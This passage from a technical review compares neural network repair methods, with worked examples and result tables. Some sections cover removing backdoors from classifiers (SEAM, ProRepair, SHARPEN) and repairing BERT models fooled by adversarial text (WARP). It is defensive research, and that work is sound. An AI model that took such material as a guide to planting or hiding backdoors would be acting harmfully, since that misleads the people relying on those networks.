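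The repaired network may keep only part of that margin, depending on when the loop stops. With very small steps, the feature in the example would stop almost exactly at (0.4, 0.4), where the two scores tie. An input that differs by a few pixels could then fall on the wrong side. Because a feature may stop well short of its target, having safe features around the target may not fully explain why the repair carries over to similar faults. An engineer who wants a definite margin can write it into the property. Hsu and colleagues build a margin into WARP, which stops only when the correct class leads by a chosen amount on every repaired input.

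Rounding can also change the result when the margin is thin. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which proves properties of edited networks using exact arithmetic, estimates that running its small models in 64-bit arithmetic changes their outputs by about 10⁻¹³. An error that small matters only for a near tie, but many systems run networks at lower precision to save time and memory. When Nusrat and Nusrat ran their repaired clinical networks in 16-bit arithmetic, every edit that had written a weight of 100,000 or more failed, and one repaired network gave the right answer on only 56.6% of requests. Small gradient steps are unlikely to produce weights that large, but the owner should still repeat the final check on the network in the form in which it will run.

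### What happens to the other inputs

The loss, the final check and the theorem involve no inputs outside the repair set, so a repair can meet the theorem's condition and still make the network wrong on other inputs it used to get right.

Suppose the update adds 0.3 to the bias behind the first feature component and subtracts 0.3 from the bias behind the second. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* calls this steering and notes that it shifts the sum entering each unit by a constant on all inputs. As long as the units stay active, every feature moves by (+0.3, −0.3). The violating input's feature moves from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.3), the center of its box, and the loss falls to zero. But an ordinary class-2 input with the feature (0.3, 0.7) moves to (0.6, 0.4), and the network now assigns it to class 1. The same happens to every class-2 input whose second component exceeded its first by less than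 0.6.

Freezing the head did not prevent damage here, because adding 0.3 to the first score and subtracting 0.3 from the second would have had the same effect on every output without changing the extractor. In general, shifting every input's features by the same amount is equivalent to editing the head. An extractor repair does less damage than a head edit does only if it moves the features of the violating inputs more than those of other inputs.

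Whether it can do so depends on what the network already computes. Suppose the extractor's last layer also receives an activation that is 1 on images with the backdoor pattern and 0 on all others. A backdoored image's feature can now move through the biases or through the weights on this activation. A bias acts like a weight on an activation that is always 1, so on a backdoored image the bias and the weight have equal gradients, change by equal amounts, and each supply half of the shift. The violating input still reaches (0.5, 0.3), but the ordinary input gets only the half from the biases. Its feature moves from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.45, 0.55), and its class stays the same.

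Real networks have many such activations, some specific to the fault and others common to most images, so the result is hard to predict. ProRepair's average accuracy loss in the main backdoor tests was under 2%, which suggests that its updates mostly affect the faulty inputs. Stopping early may also limit the damage to other inputs, but it leaves the repaired input with less margin. In the first version of the example, a loop with small steps would have stopped after a shift of about (+0.2, −0.2), which moves the ordinary input only to the edge of its class.

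Other repair methods have also caused this kind of harm. Nusrat and Nusrat tested a scripted repair that started with a description of the broken rule. It repaired all 18 networks, but in six of them it also made correct decisions wrong, on up to 5,074 requests. *RepTran* (2026), which presents a repair method for Transformers, reports both a repair rate and a break rate, which measures how much correct behavior a repair destroys.

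Some methods also use inputs other than the failures during the repair. In ProF, Ma and colleagues add the ordinary classification loss on a small set of training data as a second loss term. Hsu and colleagues give WARP a list of inputs whose predictions must not change, and they check those predictions on the repaired network. WARP's protection is stricter, because a loss term only discourages errors, but WARP protects only the inputs on its list. ProRepair has neither safeguard, because it assumes that the owner has no data beyond the failures. An owner who has some correctly classified inputs could add them to the final check or to the loss without searching for new boxes, because the head would stay the same.

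## How this differs from retraining and fine-tuning

ProRepair moves the features by gradient descent on the network's weights, the same procedure that trained the network. Engineers also correct faulty networks with several other kinds of training.

Besides full retraining on the original data plus the failures, and fine-tuning on the failures alone, existing methods include unlearning and heuristic repair. Unlearning is training meant to remove a learned behavior, such as a backdoor. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called SEAM. Heuristic repair locates the weights or neurons that seem responsible for the failures and changes only those. *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) presents one such method, I-REPAIR.

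| Method | Weights changed | Data needed | Objective | Stopping rule | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | all | original data plus failures | right labels on average | fixed number of passes, or no further gain on held-out data | none | often hours or days |
| Fine-tuning on failures | usually all | failures with labels | right labels on the failures | usually a fixed number of passes | none, unless it runs until every failure is correct | low |
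| Unlearning (SEAM) | all, mostly near the output | clean labeled data | wrong labels first, then right ones | accuracy on the clean data crosses a threshold | none | often a few minutes |
| Heuristic repair | a selected few | failures and some correctly classified inputs | correct the failures, keep the right answers | search limit, or no further gain | none | under a minute to several days |
| Feature-region repair (ProRepair) | extractor only | failures with required outputs | move each feature to its target | every listed output is correct | all listed inputs correct, or no network returned | 1 to 3 seconds in the main backdoor tests |

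### A feature as the target instead of a label

Fine-tuning usually minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With two scores y₁ and y₂, the probability of class 1 is e^y₁ / (e^y₁ + e^y₂). In the worked example, the head returns the feature's two components as its scores. The violating input's feature starts at (0.2, 0.6), where the correct class has probability 0.40 and the loss is 0.91. At the center of the proxy box, (0.5, 0.3), the output is correct, but the probability is only 0.55 and the loss is still 0.60.

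Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the gap between the scores grows without limit. To bring the loss down to 0.01, the first score must exceed the second by about 4.6. If the two components moved equally, the feature would end near (2.7, −1.9), more than eight times as far from its starting point as the box center is. ProRepair's loss is zero at the center and rises beyond it, so minimizing it doesn't push the feature further. Ordinary fine-tuning can also lower its loss by changing the head, which ProRepair does not change.

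The other two differences are less distinctive. ProRepair uses far fewer inputs than retraining, but so does fine-tuning on the failures. Other methods can also stop once the network is correct on every listed input, as ProRepair does. For example, *RepTran* describes a variant of PRoViT, a repair method for image Transformers, that fine-tunes the final layer until the network classifies the whole repair set correctly. If the network passes this test, there is the same assurance about the listed inputs as with ProRepair.

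The remaining differences are the verified feature target and the frozen head. Ma and colleagues compared the verified box with a target found by gradient descent, and compared ProRepair with SEAM, I-REPAIR and three provable methods. They did not fine-tune the extractor on labels with the same frozen head and stopping rule, so it is hard to tell how much of ProRepair's advantage over fine-tuning comes from the box and how much comes from freezing the head and stopping early.

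### When retraining is not an option, and when it is better

Retraining is slow and requires the original data. Goldberger and colleagues warn that it may also produce a network quite different from the original, in which case earlier tests of the old network provide little evidence about the new one.

Retraining also does not guarantee that the network will get the added inputs right. Training lowers the average loss over all the training data, and 50 failures added to 50,000 images make up only 0.1% of that data, so the average can be very low while all 50 are still wrong. Giving the failures more weight helps but does not guarantee that every one is corrected. In Ma and colleagues' backdoor tests, SEAM and I-REPAIR both received the 50 failures directly and usually left some of them uncorrected.

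ProRepair is faster than retraining, but not every repair method that offers a guarantee is. Ma and colleagues report that PRDNN, the provable method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, sometimes needed more than 10,000 seconds for a repair, longer than training the same network from scratch.

Retraining is the better choice when the fault is broad. A digit classifier that fails on four foggy digits in five probably had too few foggy examples in training, and retraining on thousands of them addresses that cause directly. Retraining can also rebalance the whole model, for instance by giving more weight to a class that was underrepresented in the original data, and it can add a class, which is impossible with a frozen head. Because the loss includes ordinary inputs, retraining also helps keep the model's answers on them correct. *RepTran* treats retraining and repair as complementary, with retraining used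 to improve overall performance when time and data allow, and repair used to fix particular errors when they don't.

### SEAM: forget, then recover

Zhu and colleagues start from a weakness of fine-tuning on clean data, the usual way to remove an unknown backdoor. A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so its loss on them is small and training changes the weights too little to remove the backdoor.

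SEAM makes the loss large on purpose. In the first stage, it trains the network on a small set of clean images with randomly chosen wrong labels, which change in every pass. It stops when accuracy on those images falls below a threshold, which is 20% for a ten-class network. By then the network can no longer do its proper task, and the backdoor no longer works. In the second stage, SEAM trains the network on correctly labeled clean images until accuracy recovers. The network quickly relearns its proper task from these images, which contain no examples of the backdoor.

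According to Zhu and colleagues, recovery is fast because the random labels mainly change the layers near the output and leave much of the feature extraction intact. SEAM therefore mainly changes the end of the network, which ProRepair freezes. On the digit dataset MNIST, SEAM was about 30 times faster than training from scratch.

SEAM also needs no example of the fault, so an owner can apply it to a network they only suspect is faulty, whereas ProRepair cannot start without a failing input. But SEAM does need clean data from the same distribution as the network's normal inputs. For MNIST, traffic signs and the ten-class photograph set CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used 0.1% of the training data for forgetting and 10% for recovery. Neither threshold involves the backdoor, so SEAM can finish without any sign of whether the backdoor is gone.

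In their main tests, Ma and colleagues gave SEAM an extra 1% of the training data, a tenth of that recovery set, though they helped it by using the 50 known failures in both stages. They found that SEAM generally did better with more clean data, so these scores probably understate how well it works for an owner who has plenty.

SEAM also does not transfer perfectly to other tasks. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) applied it to a botnet traffic detector and had to adapt it because the detector has only two classes. The only wrong label for each input is the other class, so the labels in the forgetting stage are no longer random.

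### I-REPAIR and the search for suspect weights

Heuristic repair adapts an idea from software debugging, where a programmer looks for the lines that run when a test fails but not when it passes. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) applies this idea with a tool called NeuRecoverLite, which looks for weights that affect the inputs the network gets wrong but not those it gets right. The tool then searches for better values for these weights using particle swarm optimization, which repeatedly moves many candidate solutions toward the best ones found so far.

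I-REPAIR uses gradients both to choose which weights to change and to change them. According to You et al., it estimates how strongly each weight influences the loss on the failures and on correctly classified inputs, then fine-tunes only the weights that matter more for the failures. Henriksen et al. designed it for network owners who don't have the training set, and report accuracy drops up to 90% smaller than with rival methods.

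You et al. got a worse result when they tested I-REPAIR on five image networks, with severe accuracy drops on four. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 690 of 5,000 test images, an accuracy of 86.22%. I-REPAIR corrected about 135 of these errors (19.59%), but it also made about 370 correct answers wrong (7.36% of all answers). Selecting the weights carefully did not protect the other inputs here, perhaps because the weights that matter most for the failures can also matter a lot for other inputs.

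### A comparison of 16 methods

You and colleagues ran that test as part of the broadest comparison of model-fixing methods so far. They collected 36 methods and could reproduce and adapt 16, which did not include ProRepair. Six of the 16 retrain or fine-tune the whole model, two change particular layers, and eight change selected neurons. The five networks ranged from an 8-layer digit classifier to a 249-layer classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They made half of each test set available for repair, kept the other half for the final measurement, and ran each method three times.

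| Level of change | Relative change in accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken, as a share of all test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

Retraining and fine-tuning have higher average accuracy and correct more errors on average, but these averages overstate their performance. You et al. excluded the five cases in which a method lowered accuracy by more than 10%, all of which came from whole-model methods. In only 11 of the 63 remaining cases did the method correct more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those 11 involved whole-model methods.

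Accuracy alone doesn't show how many correct answers retraining breaks. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that its weights are easier to edit later, corrected 36.49% of the errors on a set of 10,000 color and grayscale images, or roughly 1,250 answers. It also made about as many correct answers wrong, so accuracy stayed near 65.5%. A user who had learned when to trust the old network would have to learn this again for the new one.

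The repairs also affected properties that the methods did not aim at:

- HUDD, which groups the failures by cause and retrains on similar images, gave some of the best accuracy gains, about 5% on the color and grayscale set. It also made the networks easier to fool with small adversarial changes in every case.
- 3M-DNN, which uses a verifier to look for small changes to part of a network, worsened the gap in error rates between racial groups by 44% on a face classifier.
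- INNER, which trains suspect neurons toward the features of correctly handled inputs, narrowed that gap by 34%. But on the digit reader it left adversarial attacks succeeding 99.7% of the time.

INNER is the closest of the 16 to ProRepair because it also gives the features a target, but it has no proof that the target works. Its result on the digit reader is a reason to test robustness after a feature repair. Ma and colleagues report only accuracy and generalization for their point-wise repairs, so it is unknown whether ProRepair has a similar side effect.

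Results also got worse as networks grew. Apricot, which trains 20 smaller models to guide its changes to the weights, corrected over 70% of the digit reader's errors but only 2.62% of those on the color and grayscale set. It ruined the ImageNet network. Even on the digit reader, Apricot took almost 14 hours.

These repair rates are not directly comparable to ProRepair's 100% on its listed inputs. You et al. counted errors on images that the repair had never used, which is closer to what this report calls repair generalization. They also repaired whatever errors the network made, and those errors had no common cause, such as fog or a backdoor pattern, that would help a correction carry over to other images.

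### Two search-based methods from 2026

*RepTran* builds on *Arachne* (2019), an early method that locates suspect weights and then searches for new values. *RepTran* selects 472 weights in the last block of an image Transformer, about 0.01% of the weights in the layers it considers. It chooses them by combining *Arachne*'s measures of each weight's influence with a score for how differently a neuron behaves on inputs the network gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Differential evolution then mixes and mutates candidate sets of values, and keeps those that correct more failures and break fewer right answers.

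Across 18 kinds of error, such as mistaking one particular class for another, *RepTran* corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors on unseen images, compared with 17.1% for *Arachne*. It took 476 seconds on average, compared with 621 for *Arachne*. The same search on 472 randomly chosen weights corrected 8.3% of the errors, which is good evidence that the localization finds weights that matter.

*RepTran* also broke 1.5% of the right answers on average, compared with 0.2% for *Arachne*. Because the targeted errors are few, breaking even a small share of the right answers can create more errors than the repair fixes. In its most successful case, *RepTran* corrected 20 of 21 targeted errors but broke 0.9% of about 9,100 right answers, or roughly 80. Such a repair makes sense only if the targeted error is much more harmful than the new ones.

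*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, which decides where to repair a network by estimating how much each layer, and then each neuron in the most suspicious layers, contributes to the wrong output. The estimates use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among those who contributed to it. SHARPEN then finds new weights with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that learns which weights need to change together and doesn't use gradients.

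SHARPEN beat the best rival on a score that combines repair with accuracy, by up to 10.56% on backdoors, 5.78% on adversarial inputs and 11.82% on unfairness. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2%. For backdoors, however, SHARPEN finds the suspect neurons by comparing the faulty network with a clean one on the same input, and an owner who has a clean version could often use that instead.

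## Solving for new weights with linear and quadratic programs

Gradient descent and evolutionary search try out weights until some work, and neither shows whether a smaller change would have been enough. Other methods write the repair as an optimization problem. The unknowns are the changes to the weights, the constraints are the properties that the outputs for the violating inputs must satisfy, and the objective is to keep the changes small. If every constraint is linear, standard software either finds the best solution or proves there is none.

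### Why the exact problem is hard

Suppose all eight weights of the toy network from the start of this account may change, by amounts w₁ to w₈. Goldberger and colleagues show that the first score on the input (3, 4) is then

(1 + w₅) · ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) + (−1 + w₇) · ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

This is non-linear because it multiplies changes from different layers, such as w₅ and w₁, and because each ReLU can switch on or off as the weights change. Editing only one layer removes the products, but the ReLUs can still switch.

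Even the one-layer problem is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as the NP-complete verification problem described earlier. Tao and colleagues cite Goldberger and colleagues for this, but that paper proves only that one-layer repair is no harder than verification, by turning the repair problem into a verification problem.

Repair is also no easier than verification. Suppose g is any ReLU network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. We add a new layer in front of it with a single input fixed at 1 and every weight equal to 0.5, and let each of those weights change by at most 0.5. The new layer outputs its own weights, so choosing the weights is the same as choosing an input for g. A fast test for whether a repair exists would therefore also be a fast test for whether g has an input that produces a given kind of output, which is the verification problem.

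The output layer is an exception because no ReLU follows it. Goldberger and colleagues repair it with a linear program that minimizes the largest change to any weight. In the toy network, where the feature of (3, 4) is (0, 2), the program sets both outgoing weights of the second hidden unit to zero. Both scores become 0, and the property allows this tie. The solution is on the edge of the allowed outputs because going further would need a larger weight change. Every other input that activates only the second hidden unit now gets a tie too.

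### Fixing which units are on

To edit an earlier layer, a method can decide in advance which ReLU units are on for each listed input, and require the new weights to keep them that way. APRNN, the method of Tao and colleagues, works like this. Their example network has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(−x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x − 2)
- h₃ = ReLU(0.5x)
- output = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃ − 0.5

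The output is 0.25 at x = −1.5 and −0.25 at x = −0.5, and the property requires both to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Only h₁ is on at these two inputs. Write w for the weight into h₁ (now −1), b for that unit's bias (now 0) and c for the output bias (now −0.5). As long as h₁ stays on and the other two units stay off, the output is 0.5(wx + b) + c, which is linear in w, b and c. The program then has these constraints:

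- At x = −1.5, −0.1 ≤ −0.75w + 0.5b + c ≤ 0.1.
- At x = −0.5, −0.1 ≤ −0.25w + 0.5b + c ≤ 0.1.
- At both inputs, the sum entering h₁ is at least zero and the sums entering h₂ and h₃ are negative.

The two outputs differ by −0.5w, and this difference can be at most 0.2, so w must be at least −0.4. With w = −0.4 and b = 0, the outputs are 0.3 + c and 0.1 + c, and only c = −0.2 puts both in range. The repair therefore changes one weight, w, from −1 to −0.4 and the output bias, c, from −0.5 to −0.2. The new outputs are 0.1 and −0.1, which are again at the edge of the allowed range.

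The new output bias also changes the output for inputs that were not meant to be repaired. At x = 4, h₁ is off and the other two units both equal 2, so the original output is −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. After the repair it is 0.8. The output rises by 0.3 for every positive input, and at x = −5 it falls from 2 to 0.8. The program limits changes to the weights and to the outputs on the listed inputs, but it has no term for any other input.

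The example edits the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and the next. In general, APRNN can change the biases of every layer after the edited one, because a bias is only added, or multiplied by weights that stay fixed. Tao and colleagues report that changing these later biases improves the repairs.

### Two copies of the weights

PRDNN, the earlier method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, needs no conditions on the units because it runs two copies of the network. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The value channel uses the edited weights. A unit in the value channel outputs its weighted sum, even if negative, when its counterpart in the activation channel is on, and outputs zero when its counterpart is off. Editing the value channel cannot turn any unit on or off, so the output is exactly linear in the weights of one edited layer. For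 a smooth activation function such as tanh, the value channel uses the tangent line at the unit's weighted sum in the activation channel.

In one of their examples, a network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair must bring the outputs into the ranges −1 to −0.8 and −0.2 to 0. Let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights into the second and third hidden units, and Δ₄ the change to the third unit's bias. The new outputs are

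−0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ and −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

The total change is smallest when Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0. The solver uses Δ₃ instead of Δ₄ because each unit of Δ₃ moves the second output by 1.5, compared with 1 for Δ₄.

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that the solution is the smallest change to the chosen layer of the two-channel network that makes the repair, and that if the program has no solution, no change to that layer works. There is no such proof for APRNN, because a failure rules out only repairs that keep the chosen units on. However, APRNN produces an ordinary network, while PRDNN's repaired network needs both channels whenever it runs.

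Tao and colleagues compared the two methods on digit classifiers, with 100 foggy digits as the repair set. Both corrected all 100.

| Network | Accuracy loss, APRNN | Accuracy loss, PRDNN | Generalization, APRNN | Generalization, PRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 units wide | 1.28 | 2.13 | 31.53 | 23.34 |
| 9 layers, 100 units wide | 2.72 | 9.55 | 19.13 | 9.18 |
| 9 layers, 200 units wide | 1.38 | 3.92 | 24.69 | 6.55 |

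All figures are percentage points. The middle row is the fairest comparison because both methods started from the same layer. In the other rows, the choice of layer may explain part of the difference. PRDNN was faster on the two deeper networks, taking 11 and 15 seconds, compared with 92 and 372 seconds for the other method.

APRNN also repaired two much larger image networks, ResNet152 and VGG19, on 50 foggy photographs each. The repairs took between 30 and 45 minutes, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.32 and 0.02 points. Accuracy on the generalization sets rose by 19 and 23 points, but those sets contained the same photographs with more or less fog, which is an easier test than new photographs.

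### Bounds that depend on the new weights

APRNN can also repair whole input regions, but it has to list every corner of a region, and the number of corners grows exponentially with the input dimension. The PREPARED method, from Tao and Thakur's (2024) *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, avoids listing corners. It resembles the linear bound propagation behind ProRepair's box search, except that it treats the weights as unknowns and writes the bounds as expressions in them.

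Suppose an input x can be anything between 1 and 2, and its weight w is an unknown in the program. The largest possible value of xw is the greater of w and 2w, so an upper bound v needs only two linear constraints, v ≥ w and v ≥ 2w. If w is 3, v is at least 6, and if w is −3, v is at least −3. A ReLU unit works the same way. If u is an upper bound on the sum entering the unit, an upper bound on its output must be at least u and at least 0. For the lower bound, PREPARED multiplies the lower bound on the sum by a fixed slope between 0 and 1. In later layers, the incoming bounds are also unknowns, so PREPARED keeps the weights there fixed and changes only the biases. It then requires the bounds on the final output to satisfy the property and minimizes the change to the weights.

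Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks and safety properties from a 2022 competition for verification tools. It solved all 423 problems that required repairing one violated property, each in at most 45 seconds. The better of two rival methods, which alternated between editing and verifying, solved 185 within ten minutes. When each network had to meet all its properties at once, PREPARED succeeded on 62 of 66. The benchmark has no accuracy data, so these results don't show whether the repaired networks were still useful.

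In a test on CIFAR-10, PREPARED had to make a network classify 50 foggy images correctly even if every pixel changed slightly. It succeeded on all 50, but ordinary accuracy fell from 79.24% to 75.25%. Fine-tuning with the robust training method SABR and a verifier in the loop also succeeded on all 50, in less than half the time, but accuracy fell to 57.10%. PREPARED also made a 12-layer BERT text classifier provably robust to tiny changes on all 66 sentences in one test, but the verifier had already certified 60 of them before the edit.

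### Smaller programs for vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates them through layers that APRNN cannot edit, but its last layer is an ordinary linear layer that a linear program can repair. The difficulty is the program's size, since 768 features and 1,000 classes give it 769,000 unknowns, and each image adds 999 inequalities.

*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) reduces the program by changing only the weights of the classes that appear in the repair set. The scores of the other classes stay fixed, so a single inequality per image can require the correct score to exceed all of them. For 700 images from 14 classes, this cut the unknowns to 10,766 and the solving time from 28,115 seconds to 261. The standard program ran out of memory on larger repair sets. The new method, PRoViT, repaired 2,000 images in 24 minutes.

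They also tried fine-tuning either the last layer or the whole network until every listed image was classified correctly. The table shows the results for 2,000 weather-corrupted images from four classes, on a transformer with an original accuracy of 76.97%.

| Repair | Accuracy loss elsewhere | Generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers | 76.80 | 24.70 |
| Linear program, last layer | 0.01 | 43.82 |
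| Fine-tune last layer | 0.22 | 53.40 |
| One round of last-layer fine-tuning, then the program | 0.08 | 49.07 |

Fine-tuning all the layers left an accuracy of about 0.2%. A network that predicted only the four repaired classes would score at most 0.4%, so the fine-tuned network probably predicted little else. The linear program lowered accuracy the least, but fine-tuning the last layer generalized better. Explicitly searching for the smallest change therefore seems to preserve more accuracy on other inputs but generalize less well.

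The generalization images came from the same four classes as the repair set. If a repair made the network predict "traffic light" too often in bad weather, accuracy on these images would improve, and accuracy on clean photographs might not reveal the problem. Testing on corrupted images from the other 996 classes would reveal it.

### Constraints on gradients

When the on/off states are fixed, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is also linear in the weights of one edited layer. In APRNN's example, the gradient at x = −1.5 is 0.5w, so a limit on how steeply the output changes there is a linear constraint on w. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) use this linearity in ProGrad, which extends APRNN from outputs to gradients.

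The paper uses ProGrad mainly to correct explanations, which are heat maps calculated from gradients that show which parts of an input influenced the answer. For 100 noisy photographs that ResNet152 misclassified, ProGrad had to make each heat map match the one for the clean photograph to within 0.01. It met every constraint in 22 minutes, and ResNet152's accuracy fell from 78.31% to 78.08%. Three fine-tuning methods met under 7% of the constraints. In a Llama 3 language model with about a billion parameters, ProGrad took 9 minutes to impose such constraints on 100 sentences, and accuracy on a sentiment test barely changed.

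These tests measure how well the heat maps match, not how many of the listed inputs the edited network classifies correctly. So far, ProGrad handles only finite lists of inputs.

### Moving features with a quadratic program

WARP, which Hsu and colleagues presented in April 2026, is the closest of these methods to ProRepair. It repairs text classifiers built on BERT or its smaller version, DistilBERT. In both, a dense layer with 768 × 768 weights produces the feature, and a final layer with 2 × 768 weights turns it into two scores. Like ProRepair, WARP keeps the final layer fixed and corrects an input by moving its feature, which its solver does by editing the dense layer.

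WARP constrains the gap, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, instead of using a proxy box. Every input in the repair set must reach a gap of at least 1, and every input on a separate list, whose predictions must not change, must keep a gap of at least 0.3. WARP accepts any features that meet these constraints, and it solves for all the inputs together instead of first choosing a target for each.

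An activation function sits between the dense layer and the final layer, so the gap is not linear in the weights. WARP replaces it with a first-order approximation, its tangent at the current weights. It also limits the change so that the weighted sums entering the activation function can move in only two directions, which reduces the unknowns from 589,824 to 1,536. Each round solves the program

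minimize (ρ/2) · ‖β‖² + λ · Σ ξᵢ

subject to

- aᵢ · β + ξᵢ ≥ 1 − gapᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each input i in the repair set,
- pⱼ · β ≥ 0.3 − gapⱼ for each preserved input j.

The vector β holds the unknown changes to the weights, and aᵢ and pⱼ hold the slopes of the gaps. The slack ξᵢ is how far a repair input may fall short in this round. With the constants ρ = 2 and λ = 50, the objective penalizes a shortfall more heavily than a change to the weights. Preserved inputs get no slack. The objective is quadratic and convex, so a solver can find the best solution efficiently.

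One round may not be enough because the approximation is inexact. Suppose an input's gap is 4 · tanh(z) and z starts at 0. The tangent there has slope 4, so it reaches 1 at z = 0.25, where the true gap is only 0.98. A second round, with a new tangent at z = 0.25, raises the true gap to 0.99997. WARP repeats these rounds until the true gap of every repair input is at least 1, which took between four and six rounds in the main tests.

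Hsu and colleagues prove three theorems:

1. If the loop stops before its limit, every input in the repair set has a gap of at least 1. This follows directly from the stopping rule, which uses the real network.
2. If a round satisfies the constraints on the preserved inputs, each of them has a gap of at least 0.3. This holds only as far as the first-order approximation does. In the sentiment tests, 2 of 800 preserved inputs fell slightly short with DistilBERT and 14 of 800 with BERT, though all were still classified correctly.
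3. The predicted class of a repaired input cannot change if the vector entering the dense layer moves by at most gap / (2L), where L is the product of the spectral norms of the two weight matrices.

The proof of the third theorem takes L as the fastest rate at which the gap can change. The gap is a difference between two scores, so it can change up to √2 times as fast, but the theorem still holds because of the 2 in the denominator. The guarantee covers very little in practice. With DistilBERT, the attacked reviews in the test set were typically about 37 times the guaranteed distance from the nearest repaired input.

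### What WARP achieved on attacked text

Hsu and colleagues took the failures to repair from AdvGLUE, a collection of sentences altered to fool language models. The tasks were judging the sentiment of reviews (SST-2) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The repair sets each had between 47 and 108 sentences, and the lists of preserved inputs had 800 entries for SST-2 and 200 for RTE.

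They compared WARP with two kinds of fine-tuning on the repair set and the preserved inputs together. Full fine-tuning changed all the layers, while LoRA trained a small low-rank change to the dense layer that WARP edits. Each table cell gives the percentages for LoRA, full fine-tuning and WARP, in that order.

| Task and model | Repair set correct | Ordinary inputs correct | Unseen attacks correct |
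|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 75.9 / 100 / 100 | 97.5 / 93.6 / 91.4 | 56.7 / 50.2 / 69.0 |
| SST-2, BERT | 91.9 / 100 / 100 | 98.0 / 93.8 / 92.7 | 60.0 / 56.7 / 64.7 |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 62.7 / 100 / 100 | 97.0 / 80.8 / 83.8 | 32.3 / 36.3 / 44.1 |
| RTE, BERT | 45.5 / 100 / 100 | 99.0 / 87.4 / 86.2 | 40.6 / 40.1 / 47.9 |

WARP did best on unseen attacks in every setting, but LoRA kept far more answers on ordinary inputs correct. WARP correctly classified every input that its constraints were set to preserve, but misclassified up to 16% of the other ordinary inputs.

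The ordinary accuracies leave out any errors introduced by fine-tuning before the repair, because Hsu and colleagues defined the test sets after that step. They first train the dense layer and the final layer for up to 30 steps on eight separate examples. They keep the version in which small weight changes have the most effect on the gap, since this makes the program easier to satisfy. The ordinary test set contains only inputs that this version classifies correctly. Comparing the repaired network with the original on an unfiltered test set would show the full loss of accuracy.

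The scores on unseen attacks can also be misleading. After the preliminary step, DistilBERT classified only 20.9% of the attacked reviews correctly, and because there are two classes, reversing every answer would raise this to 79.1%. When Hsu and colleagues ran WARP with no preserved inputs, it scored 79.5% on the attacks and 0.8% on ordinary reviews, so the repair had almost exactly reversed the network's answers. With 2,400 preserved inputs, the scores were 64.3% and 95.8%. WARP still did better than LoRA on the attacks and was not far behind it on ordinary reviews, so its advantage doesn't come only from reversing answers.

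The ProRepair experiments don't include a test in which the extractor learns from labels with the head frozen. The LoRA results are the closest substitute here, but they don't settle the question, because LoRA left between 8% and 55% of the repair set uncorrected and Hsu and colleagues used only one learning rate.

### How these programs fail

A program can be infeasible, meaning that no weights satisfy all its constraints. Suppose an engineer wants APRNN's example network to output at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. The same units are on at all three inputs, so the outputs lie on a straight line and the one at x = 3 is the average of the other two. That average is at most 0.45, below the required 0.5. PRDNN cannot make this repair because its activation channel keeps the three outputs on one line. APRNN also fails with its default settings, but it succeeds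 if the engineer asks for x = 2.5 to have the on/off pattern of x = 1.5. Finding a pattern that works may take several attempts.

In WARP, only the preserved inputs can make the program infeasible, because the repair inputs have slack. The program became infeasible for BERT on RTE when Hsu and colleagues allowed the sums to move in one direction instead of two, and the resulting network got 1.2% of ordinary inputs right. An engineer should therefore check that the solver succeeded before using its weights.

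Memory is the main limit for large networks. Even for the smallest digit classifier in the comparison above, APRNN's program has 10,110 unknowns. Each of the 100 foggy digits adds 100 conditions on the hidden units and nine on the scores, for a total of 10,900. Editing the first layer instead would raise the number of unknowns to nearly 79,000. PRDNN ran out of memory on ResNet152 and VGG19 on a machine with 384 gigabytes of memory. These methods tend to edit layers near the output partly because doing so keeps the program small.

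But edits near the output can greatly reduce accuracy. PRoViT's linear program reduced the vision transformer's accuracy by 0.01 points and ResNet152's by 11.28 points on the same kind of repair. ResNet152 lost 77.92 points, almost all its accuracy, when its last layer was fine-tuned. Nawas and colleagues have no explanation for the difference between the architectures.

Small changes to the weights can also cause large changes in behavior. Goldberger and colleagues trained a digit classifier to give preset wrong answers on 100 secret images, as a mark of ownership, and then used their linear program to change those answers by editing the output layer. Changing one answer lowered average accuracy from 97% to 87%, and changing five lowered it to 59%. Changing 25 lowered it to about 9%, even though no weight moved by more than about 2. These images are an extreme case, because the network was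 trained to memorize them. Minimizing the total weight change instead of the largest single change kept average accuracy at 86% after five changed answers, since it altered a few weights a lot and left most unchanged.

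## Correcting features or outputs at run time while the weights stay fixed

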